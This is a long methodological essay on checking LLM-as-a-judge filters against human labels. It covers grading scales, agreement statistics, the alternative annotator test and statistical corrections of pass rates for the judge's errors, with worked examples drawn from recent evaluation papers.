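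Judges also seem to agree with people more often when there are only two grades. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people write 2,593 criteria for long reports by AI research tools. Human annotators and three language models graded each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied.

Agreement was measured with macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for each grade. A grade's F1 combines the share of the judge's items in that grade that humans also put there and the share of the humans' items in that grade that the judge also put there. A score of 1 is perfect agreement. Macro F1 was 0.53 to 0.57 with three grades and 0.72 to 0.76 with two.

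These figures aren't directly comparable, because guessing at random among equally common grades gives a macro F1 of 0.50 with two grades and 0.33 with three. Part of the advantage of YES and NO therefore comes from having fewer grades.

The more serious problem is where the two-grade figures came from. The judges didn't answer a separate yes-or-no question. Sharma and colleagues took the three-grade verdicts and counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". Here is an invented set of 100 verdicts:

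| | Judge: satisfied | Judge: partially | Judge: not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: satisfied** | 37 | 9 | 4 |
| **Human: partially** | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| **Human: not satisfied** | 5 | 7 | 18 |

The judge and the human agree on 61 items, and macro F1 is 0.55. Merging the two lower grades removes the 13 disagreements between "partially" and "not satisfied", which raises agreement to 74 items and macro F1 to 0.74. Both F1 values are in the ranges that Sharma and colleagues report, although the judge graded the items only once. Their result shows that people and models often disagree about partial success. Testing whether a judge performs better with only two options would require a second run with a yes-or-no prompt.

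Merging grades also requires choosing how strict to be. Google Gemini's report tool satisfied 67.7% of its criteria, by weight, when a partial success earned half credit, and 61.5% when it earned none. Full credit would have given 73.9%. A judge that can answer only YES or NO has to make this choice for every borderline statement, such as "Dropout usually improves generalization", and may not make it consistently.

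Comparisons among the two-grade results are safer because they have the same baseline. Adding short examples to the criteria raised macro F1 by one to three points. Having a language model rewrite the criteria at greater length lowered it to between 0.51 and 0.56, barely better than guessing. Anyone who has a model rewrite a rubric should probably test the new version against human labels before using it.

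The results in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) appear to contradict the case for two grades. Twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales. The researchers compared the average human and model scores using intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the scores are identical and falls when one side scores consistently higher. The correlation was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on the 0–100 scale and 0.805 on the 0–10 scale.

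But Li and colleagues didn't test a two-grade scale, so their experiment can't show that 0 to 5 is better than YES or NO. Raters could also use fractions such as 3.7, which made the shortest scale as fine as the longest. The experiment therefore tested the numbers at the ends of the scale more than the number of grades.

The 0-to-5 scale wasn't best for every task. Agreement was highest on the 0-to-100 scale for comparing the meaning of sentences, and on the 0-to-10 scale for judging chatbot answers. The benchmark closest to judging knowledge statements was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that test whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Agreement there was only 0.57 even on the best scale. The choice of model mattered more than the scale. On the 0-to-5 scale, agreement with the human average ranged from 0.60 for a small Mistral model to 0.82 for GPT-4o.

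The labels on a scale can shift strictness, just as the wording of a question can. In another experiment by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, models rated the toxicity of sentences on one of two seven-point scales, 1 to 7 or −3 to 3. The models' average ratings differed from the human averages by 0.13 points on the first scale and 0.31 on the second, mostly because the models rated toxicity too high. They may have treated 0 as "neutral" rather than the middle of the scale. Longer prompts that explained the grades reduced the problem.

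A graded score helps a filter mainly by making the cut-off visible. A researcher can keep every statement that scores at least 4 out of 5, then check whether the ranking of models changes with a cut-off of 3 or 5. If the ranking is the same at all three cut-offs, the judge's strictness probably didn't determine it. If the judge recorded only YES or NO, the researcher has to run it again with a different prompt to make the same check.

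A score doesn't show why the judge rejected a statement, though. A judge might give 2 points out of 5 to both "Neural networks learn from data" and "Adam's default learning rate in PyTorch is 0.1", and a researcher would still have to read them to find out that only the second is false.

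## Comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels

To find out whether a judge is too strict or too lenient for a particular audit, people have to label a sample of the same statements. Many researchers skip this step. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the audit) used language models to sort 14,171 conference papers and analysed 3,334 about generating text. A language model served as a judge in 679 of those papers, and their researchers compared it with human judgement in 254, or 37%. Those 254 are fewer than 8% of all 3,334 papers, most of which had no judge, but Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite the 8% as a share of the studies that used one.

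Another 179 papers had both a judge and human evaluators but didn't compare them. The comparison would often have been easy, since about three quarters of these papers measured at least one quality with both. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) reviewed a narrower field, research on how well models signal their own uncertainty. They found a check against human labels in 14 of 61 papers with automated judges (23%), though they also counted simple word-matching programs as judges.

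### The 96 statements

Yang and colleagues checked their judge against human labels on 96 statements from four domains (deep learning, machine learning systems, probabilistic methods and transformer architecture) and three generation strategies. The judge had approved half of them and rejected half. Machine learning researchers then labelled each one blind, seeing only the statement and its domain.

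Taking equal numbers was a good decision. The judge approves about 86% of statements in the main audit, so a random sample of 96 would have contained only about 13 rejections, too few to learn much about what the filter rejects.

The paper reports percentages, and only one set of counts fits them:

| | Judge approved | Judge rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Humans accepted** | 47 correct passes | 9 false rejections | 56 |
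| **Humans rejected** | 1 false pass | 39 correct rejections | 40 |
| **Total** | 48 | 48 | 96 |

The judge and the annotators agreed on 47 + 39 = 86 of the 96 statements, or 89.6%. Two labellers who guessed would also agree on some, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

1. The judge approved 48 of 96 statements (0.500), and the annotators accepted 56 of 96 (0.583).
2. If the two had labelled independently at these rates, both would have said "valid" for 0.500 × 0.583 = 0.292 of the statements and both "invalid" for 0.500 × 0.417 = 0.208. The agreement expected by chance is the sum, 0.500.
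3. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible: (0.896 − 0.500) ÷ (1 − 0.500) = 0.79.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The paper describes its kappa of 0.79 as "substantial", which follows the usual conventions. In this design, kappa gives no information beyond the agreement rate. The judge's verdicts were split evenly, so chance agreement is 0.5 however the annotators answer, and kappa is always twice the agreement rate minus one.

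Kappa is more useful than raw agreement when most of the labels are the same. The hypothetical judge that passed eight of ten invalid statements agreed with the human about as often as this one, but its kappa is only 0.24.

### Reading the error rates

The paper reports a "false negative" rate of 18.8%, which is the share of the judge's rejected statements that were valid (9 of 48). The term normally means the share of valid statements that the judge rejects, which in this sample is 9 of 56, or 16.1%. Neither figure is the false negative rate for the full audit, because rejected statements make up half of the sample but only about a seventh of the audit. Estimating that rate requires reweighting the sample.

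The rates are also very uncertain because there are so few statements. An exact 95% interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a count. With 1 false pass in 48, the interval for the share of invalid statements among those the judge approved runs from about 0.05% to 11%. If the true share were at the upper end, a sample of 48 would contain no more than one false pass only 2.5% of the time. For 9 false rejections in 48, the interval runs from about 9% to 33%.

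Yang and colleagues conclude from the nine false rejections that the judge is conservative and that their counts of valid statements are therefore lower bounds. That conclusion holds only if the judge wrongly rejects more statements than it wrongly approves. In the main audit, the judge approved more than six times as many statements as it rejected. If 19% of its rejections were wrong, errors in 3% of its approvals would cancel them out, and 3% is well within the interval.

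The intervals also assume that the sample resembles the statements in the audit. If the 96 labelled statements were spread evenly, there were four for each combination of domain, strategy and verdict. The main comparisons between models used one strategy and three of the four domains, so at most 24 of the labelled statements would come from that strategy and those domains.

The paper doesn't report which models wrote the 96 statements. They may all have come from the largest Llama, since the paper describes running several strategies only on that model. If so, the study can't show whether the judge makes the same errors on a small model's statements as on a large one's, and every ranking in the paper assumes that it does.

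The results for each domain rest on 12 approved and 12 rejected statements:

| Domain | False passes | False rejections | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 91.7% |
| Machine learning systems | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 95.8% |
| Probabilistic methods | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 83.3% |
| Transformer architecture | 0 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 87.5% |

Yang and colleagues identify probabilistic methods as the domain where the judge is least certain, but the result there differs from that for machine learning systems by three statements. If the judge were equally good in both domains, a gap at least that large would still occur about a third of the time. The judge had no false passes among the 12 statements it approved in the other three domains, but this is also weak evidence because it is compatible with a true false-pass rate of up to 26%.

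Still, the conclusion about catastrophic forgetting came from the code-tuned model's low pass rate in the probabilistic methods domain. I would want more than 12 rejected statements to support such a claim, particularly when the annotators would have kept three of them.

### Zero factual errors in 56 statements

The paper also reports a factual error rate of 0% across 56 "human-validated" statements. The annotators confirmed 45 as correct and called the other 11 "niche but plausible".

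The paper doesn't explain the number 56, but it matches the number of statements the annotators accepted (47 plus 9). The most likely explanation is that the truth check covered only those. If so, the result is close to circular, because the annotators would already have rejected any statement they recognized as false. The 56 would also include nine statements the judge had rejected and omit the one that the judge approved and the annotators rejected, which is an obvious place to look for a factual error.

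So we can't infer much from the 0% about how many false statements get past the judge. Even at face value, no errors in 56 statements is compatible with a true error rate of up to 6%. The 11 niche statements add to the uncertainty, because a careful expert might call a statement about an unfamiliar algorithm "plausible" even if one exponent were wrong. If all 11 were false, the error rate would be 20%.

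### How far to trust the human labels

Yang and colleagues don't report how many annotators they had, how often the annotators agreed with one another or whether they could look anything up. The kappa of 0.79 between the judge and the annotators is hard to interpret without the kappa between annotators. If that is also 0.79, the judge is about as good as another annotator, but if it is 0.95, the judge is clearly worse.

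In other studies, agreement between human raters varies with the task. Ilia and Aziz had two people mark a model's answers to factual questions as right or wrong, using a list of accepted answers. Kappa was 0.88 on ordinary trivia questions and 0.75 on ambiguous ones. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had people rate sentences, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86 for sentiment and 0.68 for toxicity, which is more subjective. Judging whether a technical statement is informative, with no answer list, is probably closer to the harder tasks. The crowdworkers who judged usefulness for *GenericsKB* agreed even less.

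Even annotators who agree with one another may be measuring the wrong thing. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared a judge's scores with two sets of human ratings of the same 1,600 news summaries. Three experts produced one set and five crowdworkers produced the other, using the same instructions. The judge's scores correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.43 to 0.61, depending on which quality was rated, but with the crowdworkers' ratings at only 0.03 to 0.07.

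Each crowdworker's ratings correlated with the average of the other four at 0.61 to 0.63, so the ratings weren't random. But they varied with the article being summarized and not measurably with the system that wrote the summary, so they couldn't be used to rank systems. The experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. A judge 64 times larger than the smallest one tested agreed much more with the experts (0.55 instead of 0.13) but no more with the crowdworkers.

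Narayanan tested one family of older models on one dataset and couldn't identify why the two groups differed. The experts had also rated in two rounds and could see one another's first scores in the second, which might explain some of the difference. Students and researchers could differ just as consistently about which knowledge statements are informative. A judge could match either group, so an agreement figure means little unless the paper describes who gave the human labels.

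### Criteria that change during labelling

People also change their minds about the rubric as they apply it. Shankar (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this "criteria drift" and observed it in users of EvalGen, a tool that proposes criteria and judging prompts, asks the user to grade some outputs and then selects the prompts that best match those grades. Users needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out what their criteria were. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs they had seen, so nobody could have written a complete rubric in advance.

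This would happen quickly with the audit prompt. An annotator might reject "Kingma and Ba introduced the Adam optimizer in 2014" as field history, then see a sentence with both a date and a mechanism, decide that dated facts should count, and accept similar statements from then on. The first label would be inconsistent with the later ones, and a judge that correctly followed the original wording would be marked wrong on the later statements.

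The remedy is to treat the first batch as practice. The annotators label it independently, discuss their disagreements and revise the rubric. They then label a fresh sample with the final rubric, which the judge also uses. Practice can help a lot, as it did for the Claimify annotators. The practice statements shouldn't count towards the final result, because a rubric revised to fit them will do well on them.

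Discussion can also inflate agreement between annotators. The experts in the news summary data went from an alpha of 0.41 to 0.71 once they could see their colleagues' scores. Some of the increase came from clearing up misunderstandings and some probably came from deference, so a paper should report the agreement from before the annotators saw each other's labels.

### Could the judge replace an annotator?

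There is no obvious level of agreement at which a judge becomes good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead propose a yes-or-no test of whether the judge matches a group of annotators about as well as a member of the group does. The test needs at least three annotators and, by their estimate, 50 to 100 labelled items.

1. Set one annotator aside.
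2. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators whose label the judge matches. Do the same for the annotator set aside.
3. Calculate how often the judge does at least as well as that annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Use a statistical test to check whether the judge's figure is higher than the annotator's minus an allowance. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the judge is: 0.2 if the annotators are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled non-experts and 0.1 if they are crowdworkers.
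5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The *winning rate* is the share of annotators the judge beats, and it passes with a rate of at least 0.5.

The judge's figure from step 3, averaged over the annotators, is its *advantage probability*, which is meant for comparing judges.

Suppose a judge does better than one annotator on 8 of 100 statements, does worse on 12 and ties on 80. Ties count for both, so the judge scores 0.88 and the annotator 0.92. With the allowance for experts, the judge beats this annotator easily. With the allowance for crowdworkers, it doesn't, because the gap of 0.04 is not far enough below 0.1 for a sample of 100. The same labels can therefore give different results depending on whether experts or crowdworkers produced them.

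The ties are a bigger problem for a validity filter. If three experts label 100 statements identically, 90 as valid and 10 as invalid, a judge that approves everything ties with each expert on 90 statements and loses on 10. The gap of 0.10 is half the allowance, which is small enough for the result to be statistically significant. The judge therefore counts as beating all three experts, with a winning rate of 1, even though it hasn't caught a single invalid statement. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for unbalanced labels, and anyone testing a filter should use it or sample equal numbers of valid and invalid statements.

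*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor that handles this case better. A program repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the judge's, and measures agreement among the three labels before and after. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. By default, the judge passes if the replacement is reasonably certain to raise disagreement by less than 10%. In the example with the three experts, using labels from the judge that approves everything lowers alpha from 1 to about 0.47, so the judge fails.

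The newer test also works when different people label different items, as they often do in large projects. About 100 items were usually enough. Omar and colleagues advise against using it if human agreement is below 0.2, because the labels then share too little signal to preserve. They tried 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%. Choosing the best of five prompting methods for each combination raised this to 47%, which may be slightly too high because each judge had five chances to pass. Results depended mostly on the dataset, so passing on one task is weak evidence that a model can be trusted on another.

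### The test in a biology benchmark

*Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the original test to a filter that resembles the audit. Its benchmark, DBench-Bio, turns the abstracts of new biology papers into question-and-answer pairs. A judge scores each pair from 1 to 5 for relevance to the field, clarity, and centrality, meaning whether the pair is about the paper's main finding. The filter keeps only pairs that score at least 4 for relevance and 5 for both clarity and centrality.

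Three biology experts assessed 200 pairs. The researchers also tested a separate judge task, scoring models' answers against the reference answer:

| | Winning rate | Advantage probability | Agreement among experts (Gwet's AC1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relevance** | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| **Clarity** | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| **Centrality** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| **Scoring answers** | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

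One advantage of this design over a single overall label is that it tests each criterion separately. The judge passed the test for every criterion, but the results for the three filter criteria may not mean much, because Gwet's AC1, another agreement measure corrected for chance, stays high when nearly all items get the same label. The invented judge with a kappa of 0.24, for example, has an AC1 of 0.89. AC1 values of 0.93 to 0.99 on a five-point scale suggest that the experts gave almost every pair the same score, presumably a high one.

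If so, a judge that gave every pair full marks would also have passed, and the test can't show that the filter catches bad pairs. The paper doesn't report how the experts' scores were distributed or whether the 200 pairs came from before or after the filter, so this is a guess, though I think a fairly safe one. The result for scoring answers is more informative, since the experts disagreed more there.

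The winning rate of 0.90 is also odd. As Calderon and colleagues point out, with three annotators a judge can beat none, one, two or all three, so the only possible rates are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. An average over many random subsets of the data could produce 0.90, and they report such averages in some of their experiments. The DBench-Bio paper doesn't explain the figure.

### A study that could settle more

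A stronger version of the 96-statement study would start by giving the annotators the judge's rubric, including a rule for conflicts such as dated facts. The paper describes what the annotators saw but doesn't mention the rubric. If the annotators used their own definitions of knowledge, some of the nine false rejections may reflect different definitions rather than mistakes by the judge.

They should also label each criterion separately, because a judge can be good at one and poor at another. On the skin images that Calderon and colleagues used, all the models tested passed on features involving color but struggled with features involving shape. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues found moderately high typical correlations between judges and people for overall quality, but values near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence. With separate labels, the nine false rejections could be sorted into true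 statements that the judge rejected as false and informative ones that it rejected as generic.

To label whether statements are true, annotators need access to papers and software documentation, and a third answer for claims they can't settle. With these, they would have resolved most of the 11 "niche but plausible" statements, or at least kept them out of the count of correct ones. At least two people should label every statement, and three would allow the alternative annotator test.

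The number of statements people need to label depends on how precise the estimates must be. If about 2% of approved statements are invalid, estimating that rate to within 1.5 percentage points takes roughly 335 approved statements. If about 19% of rejections are wrong, estimating that rate to within 5 points takes roughly 235 rejected statements. Niwa and colleagues paid $7.50 a claim for careful checking. At that price, labeling all 570 statements would cost about $4,300, though experts in machine learning may well charge more.

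Easier judgements need less checking against human labels. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked models about invented people and companies, and used a judge to decide whether each response was a refusal or a made-up answer. This required no fact-checking, because any definite answer about a person or company that doesn't exist is made up. A manual check of 200 random responses agreed with the judge on all of them, which puts the judge's error rate below about 2%.

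A study meant to support a ranking of models also needs enough statements from each model. Ilia and Aziz ranked seven ways of estimating a model's confidence, once with human verdicts on its answers and once with each of several automated judges. Judges that matched people well usually kept the best method near the top, while poor ones often dropped it to fourth place or lower. But a judge's overall quality only roughly predicted how much it distorted the ranking, because the distortion also depended on whether the judge's errors fell on answers the model was confident about.

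## Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

Once researchers know how often a judge errs in each direction, they can estimate what share of a whole collection is valid, including the unlabelled statements. The 96 labelled statements from Yang and colleagues need an adjustment first, because the judge had rejected half of them but only about 14% of the statements in the main audit.

Take 1,000 statements, of which the judge approves 860 and rejects 140. The annotators accepted 47 of the 48 approved statements in the sample and 9 of the 48 rejected ones. Applying those shares to the 860 and the 140 gives this table:

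| | Judge approves | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | 842 | 26 | 868 |
| **Invalid** | 18 | 114 | 132 |
| **Total** | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

About 86.8% of the statements are valid. Sensitivity is 842 of 868, or 97%, and specificity is 114 of 132, or 86%. Without the reweighting, the sample gives a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 97.5%, which makes the judge look much stricter than it is.

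These figures are only an illustration, because the sample covers more fields and questioning strategies than the Llama runs.

A figure from a half-and-half sample needs no weights if it concerns only one of the judge's labels. *Dear Algo* (2026) describes an audit of a search and recommendation system whose judge had labelled 48,876 results as relevant, partly relevant or irrelevant. The researchers sampled more of the two rarer labels, so for figures that combine labels they weighted each result by the inverse of its chance of selection. They needed no weights for the share of "relevant" verdicts that people confirmed. In the same way, 47 of 48 is a fair estimate for approved statements alone, but sensitivity and specificity need weights because they combine approved and rejected statements.

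Weighting also can't correct a biased sample if nobody knows how the researchers chose it. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, used labels from another language model to check an automatic scorer that flagged unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. For one type of prompt, 67% of the scorer's flags were right in a sample with a larger share of difficult cases, compared with 96% in a balanced sample. A team that picks the most interesting statements to label could get a similarly distorted estimate of its judge's accuracy.

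### The correction formula

The judge approves most of the valid statements and some of the invalid ones, so:

Pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The "true rate" is the share of statements that are valid. Solving for it gives the correction that Lee and colleagues recommend:

True rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. With the figures from the table:

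(0.860 + 0.864 − 1) ÷ (0.970 + 0.864 − 1) = 0.724 ÷ 0.834 = 0.868

This necessarily matches the table because the error rates came from it. With the unweighted rates of 84% and 97.5%, the formula would give an impossible valid share of 102.5%.

The formula is more useful for a new collection of different quality. Suppose the judge has the same error rates but assesses statements from a weaker model, and only 60% of them are valid. It approves 63.6% of them. Someone who assumes that 47 in 48 approved statements and 9 in 48 rejected ones are still valid would estimate a valid share of 69%. The formula gives the correct 60%. When a model writes more bad statements, the judge approves more of them, so the share of approved statements that are valid falls even if the judge hasn't changed.

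Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation. They kept the valid share of the test collection at 50% and varied the share in the labelled sample from 25% to 75%. Of the five methods they compared, only this formula stayed unbiased.

### When the denominator is small

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, measures how well the judge separates valid from invalid statements. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25, like the lenient judges of programming feedback, approves 96% of valid items and 75% of invalid ones, so its pass rate can only range from 75% to 96%. The formula stretches this 21-point range to cover 0% to 100%.

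If 92.5% of the items are valid, this judge approves 94.4%, and the formula correctly returns 92.5%. But a small error in any of the inputs can change the result a lot:

| Error in the inputs | Estimated valid share |
|---|---|
| None | 92.5% |
| Pass rate one point too high | 97.3% |
| Sensitivity one point too high | 88.3% |
| Sensitivity two points too low | 102.2% |
| Specificity five points too high | 93.9% |

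A one-point error in the pass rate moves the estimate by 4.8 points, compared with 1.2 points for the judge in the first table. Errors in specificity matter less here because so few items are invalid.

Lee and colleagues truncate impossible interval limits to 0% or 100%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies a similar rule when estimating the share of review-comment pairs that are similar. Its judge had correctly classified 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so it would mislabel about 3.2% of dissimilar pairs as similar. The researchers therefore set the corrected share to zero whenever the judge labeled less than that percentage of all pairs as similar.

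### The interval, and which statements to label

A corrected rate is uncertain because the pass rate, the sensitivity and the specificity are all estimates. Lee and colleagues combine the three uncertainties:

Variance = (A + B + C) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

- A = pass rate × (1 − pass rate) ÷ number of statements judged
- B = (1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ number of invalid statements labelled
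- C = true rate² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ number of valid statements labelled

The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance to each side of its center. For small samples, the calculation first adds one right and one wrong verdict to the counts for sensitivity and for specificity, and about two passes and two fails to the counts for the pass rate. It also shifts the center slightly. Without the added verdicts, a judge that was right about ten out of ten invalid statements would be treated as never wrong about invalid statements.

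Running the judge on more statements reduces only A. In an audit of 36,000 statements, A is already close to zero, so the interval's width depends almost entirely on the human labels. The intervals can be wide. They averaged 18 to 27 points, depending on the chatbot, when Lee and colleagues estimated how often people preferred each of six chatbots to its rivals.

They also propose a way to divide a fixed number of labels, and the division is between valid and invalid statements, not between approved and rejected ones. They label about ten of each to get rough error rates, then choose the rest so that:

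Invalid ÷ valid ≈ (1 ÷ pass rate − 1) × √((1 − specificity) ÷ (1 − sensitivity))

For the judge in the first table, the ratio is about 0.35, so 200 labels should cover 149 valid and 51 invalid statements. But nobody knows which statements are invalid before labelling them. A random 200 would contain only about 26 invalid statements, and finding 51 would take nearly 390 labels. Taking the invalid statements from those the judge rejected would make its specificity appear to be 100%, unless the results were reweighted.

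The valid share could also be estimated from the same labels without a judge. The table below shows approximate 95% margins for 200 labels, calculated from the usual variance formulas. "Weighted by verdict" means stratified sampling, with approved and rejected statements as the strata.

| Use of 200 labels | Judge from the first table | Lenient judge (0.96 and 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| **Random sample, no judge** | ±4.7 points | ±3.7 points |
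| **Correction formula** | ±3.4 points | ±14.7 points |
| **Weighted by verdict** | ±2.7 points | ±3.5 points |

With the lenient judge, the formula is far worse than ignoring the judge. It would usually be worse even than the raw pass rate, which is only two points too high. Weighting by verdict is best in both columns, but it requires labels from the collection under study.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, made a similar comparison with real judges. Eight models judged one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, which gives 56 pairings. The formula needed fewer human labels than a random sample in only 6 of them, even ignoring the work of finding enough wrong answers to label. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its verdicts would take four times as many labels as checking GPT-5.5's answers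 directly. On questions with images, the formula didn't save labels in any pairing.

Lee and colleagues also found that none of seven judges reduced the number of human labels needed for chatbot comparisons, though one did on an easier benchmark. The main reason to use the formula is therefore to reuse old labels on new collections.

### Are the published counts lower bounds?

Yang and colleagues claim that their counts are lower bounds, but this depends on a small difference. For every 1,000 statements, the judge wrongly rejects about 26 and wrongly approves about 18, so the estimated share of valid statements is only 0.8 points above the 86% pass rate. One more false pass among the 48 approved statements would lower that estimate to 85.0%, below the pass rate.

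The sampling limits show the same problem. Combining the extremes of the two intervals (0.05% to 11% invalid among approved statements, 9% to 33% valid among rejected ones) gives:

Lowest: 0.86 × 0.89 + 0.14 × 0.09 = 0.78

Highest: 0.86 × 0.9995 + 0.14 × 0.33 = 0.91

Both estimates are unlikely to be at their limits at once, so this range of 78% to 91% is wider than a true 95% interval. A simpler approximation gives 83% to 91%, but that is probably too narrow because there was only one false pass. Both ranges extend below 86%, so the sample doesn't establish that the counts are lower bounds.

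The claim is also unlikely to hold for every model. With the error rates from the first table, the pass rate is too low when more than 82% of a model's statements are valid and too high when fewer are. Correcting for these errors would lower the code-tuned model's pass rate in probabilistic methods from 60.1% to about 56% and leave its general-purpose counterpart's at 81%, widening the gap between them.

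The comparison between the two larger Llamas is much less certain. Their pass rates, 89.0% and 87.7%, are 1.3 points apart, while the range above is 13 points wide. Much of that uncertainty would cancel if the judge made the same errors on both models, and the corrected gap would then be about 1.6 points in the same direction. But the judge could produce the whole gap by wrongly rejecting 1.5 more of every 100 valid statements from the largest model.

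### Borrowing error rates from another model

Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for the labelled sample and the new collection. If the judge's error rates are the same for two models, its errors only shrink the difference between the models' pass rates by a constant factor. In an example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% shrink every difference to 85% of its true size. If the error rates differ between the models, this constant factor doesn't apply, and researchers need human labels for statements from both.

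Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when one model's error rates serve for another. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions. A judge read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the right option. Fiedler labelled the judge's errors from the answer key and corrected both pass rates with the error rates measured on Qwen. These are the results for biology, with Mistral Large as the judge:

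| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True accuracy** | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 points |
| **Judge's sensitivity** | 74.6% | 98.8% | |
| **Judge's specificity** | 34.8% | 39.5% | |
| **Pass rate** | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 points |
| **Corrected with Qwen's error rates** | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 points |
| **Corrected with each model's own** | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 points |

The estimates are medians of repeated simulations, so the differences don't match exactly. Gemma was the better model, but the judge rejected a quarter of its correct answers and almost none of Qwen's. The borrowed correction treated those rejections as evidence of wrong answers, which made the error much larger. Its 95% interval, from −49 to −19 points, excluded the true difference. Using the judge's error rates for each model avoided this mistake but widened the interval to between −64 and +53 points.

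Fiedler derives the error from borrowing:

Error = (true rate × difference in sensitivity − (1 − true rate) × difference in specificity) ÷ J

Each difference is the model's own rate minus the borrowed one. J, usually called Youden's index, is the denominator of the correction formula, calculated for the model that supplied the rates. For Gemma, the result is about −46 points, which accounts for most of the gap between 76.6% and 24.4%.

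Fiedler proposes checking two things before trusting a corrected comparison. J should be large enough for each model, since a low J makes every correction unstable, and the difference in J between the models (ΔJ) should be close to zero. In biology, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and the interval for ΔJ clearly excluded zero, so the checks would have flagged this comparison.

A borrowed correction can pass both checks and still be wrong. In mathematics, J was 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval for ΔJ included zero. The two models were practically tied, but the borrowed correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. The checks can miss such errors because ΔJ can be small when sensitivity and specificity differ in opposite directions, and because a small sample can easily miss a real difference.

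An alternative called PPI++ starts with the share of the model's labelled statements that humans passed. It then adjusts that share for the difference between the judge's pass rates in the full collection and in the labelled sample. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is less informative, so a useless judge does little harm to the estimate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares such methods with the correction formula, and Fiedler reports that they were more efficient. In the biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. PPI++ also needs new human labels for every model.

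Crayton's results show that a small set of labels can leave both the scorer's error rates and the corrected pass rates uncertain. With 48 labelled responses for each of six types of prompt, the scorer's false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3%, and even differences that large weren't statistically clear. Two of the prompts had scorer pass rates 11.3 points apart. Correcting each prompt's pass rate with its own error rates reduced the difference to 3.2 points, with an interval from −15 to +20.

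For the Llamas, the safest approach would be to label approved and rejected statements from each model and weight them by verdict. If the judge is about as good as in the first table, 190 labels per model would measure a difference between two models to within four points, which is enough to check the gap of almost eight points between the smallest Llama and the middle one. Narrowing that to within 1.3 points would take about 1,800 labels per model, which would cost about $27,000 for the two larger models at $7.50 a label.

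### Estimating models and judges together

Jain and colleagues estimate the quality of several models and the error rates of several judges at the same time. In their experiment on programming feedback, 14 models wrote comments and the same 14 judged them, which gives 196 pass rates. The formula for the pass rate should hold for each one, with 42 unknowns in total, one for each writer (its share of valid comments) and two for each judge (its sensitivity and specificity).

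A program searches for the 42 values that best reproduce the 196 pass rates. The pass rates alone don't determine these values, because excellent writers with accurate judges can produce nearly the same rates as mediocre writers with lenient judges. The program therefore penalizes values that conflict with human labels, which are available for some of the writers. Errors in specificity get the heaviest penalty, ten times that for errors in sensitivity. To assess a new writer, the researchers run all the judges on its comments, add the pass rates to the data and repeat the search.

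People had labelled the comments of six writers. Jain and colleagues gave the program the labels for some of the writers and measured its largest error on the others. The largest error averaged 15.8 percentage points with no labelled writers and fell to 1.2 points with five.

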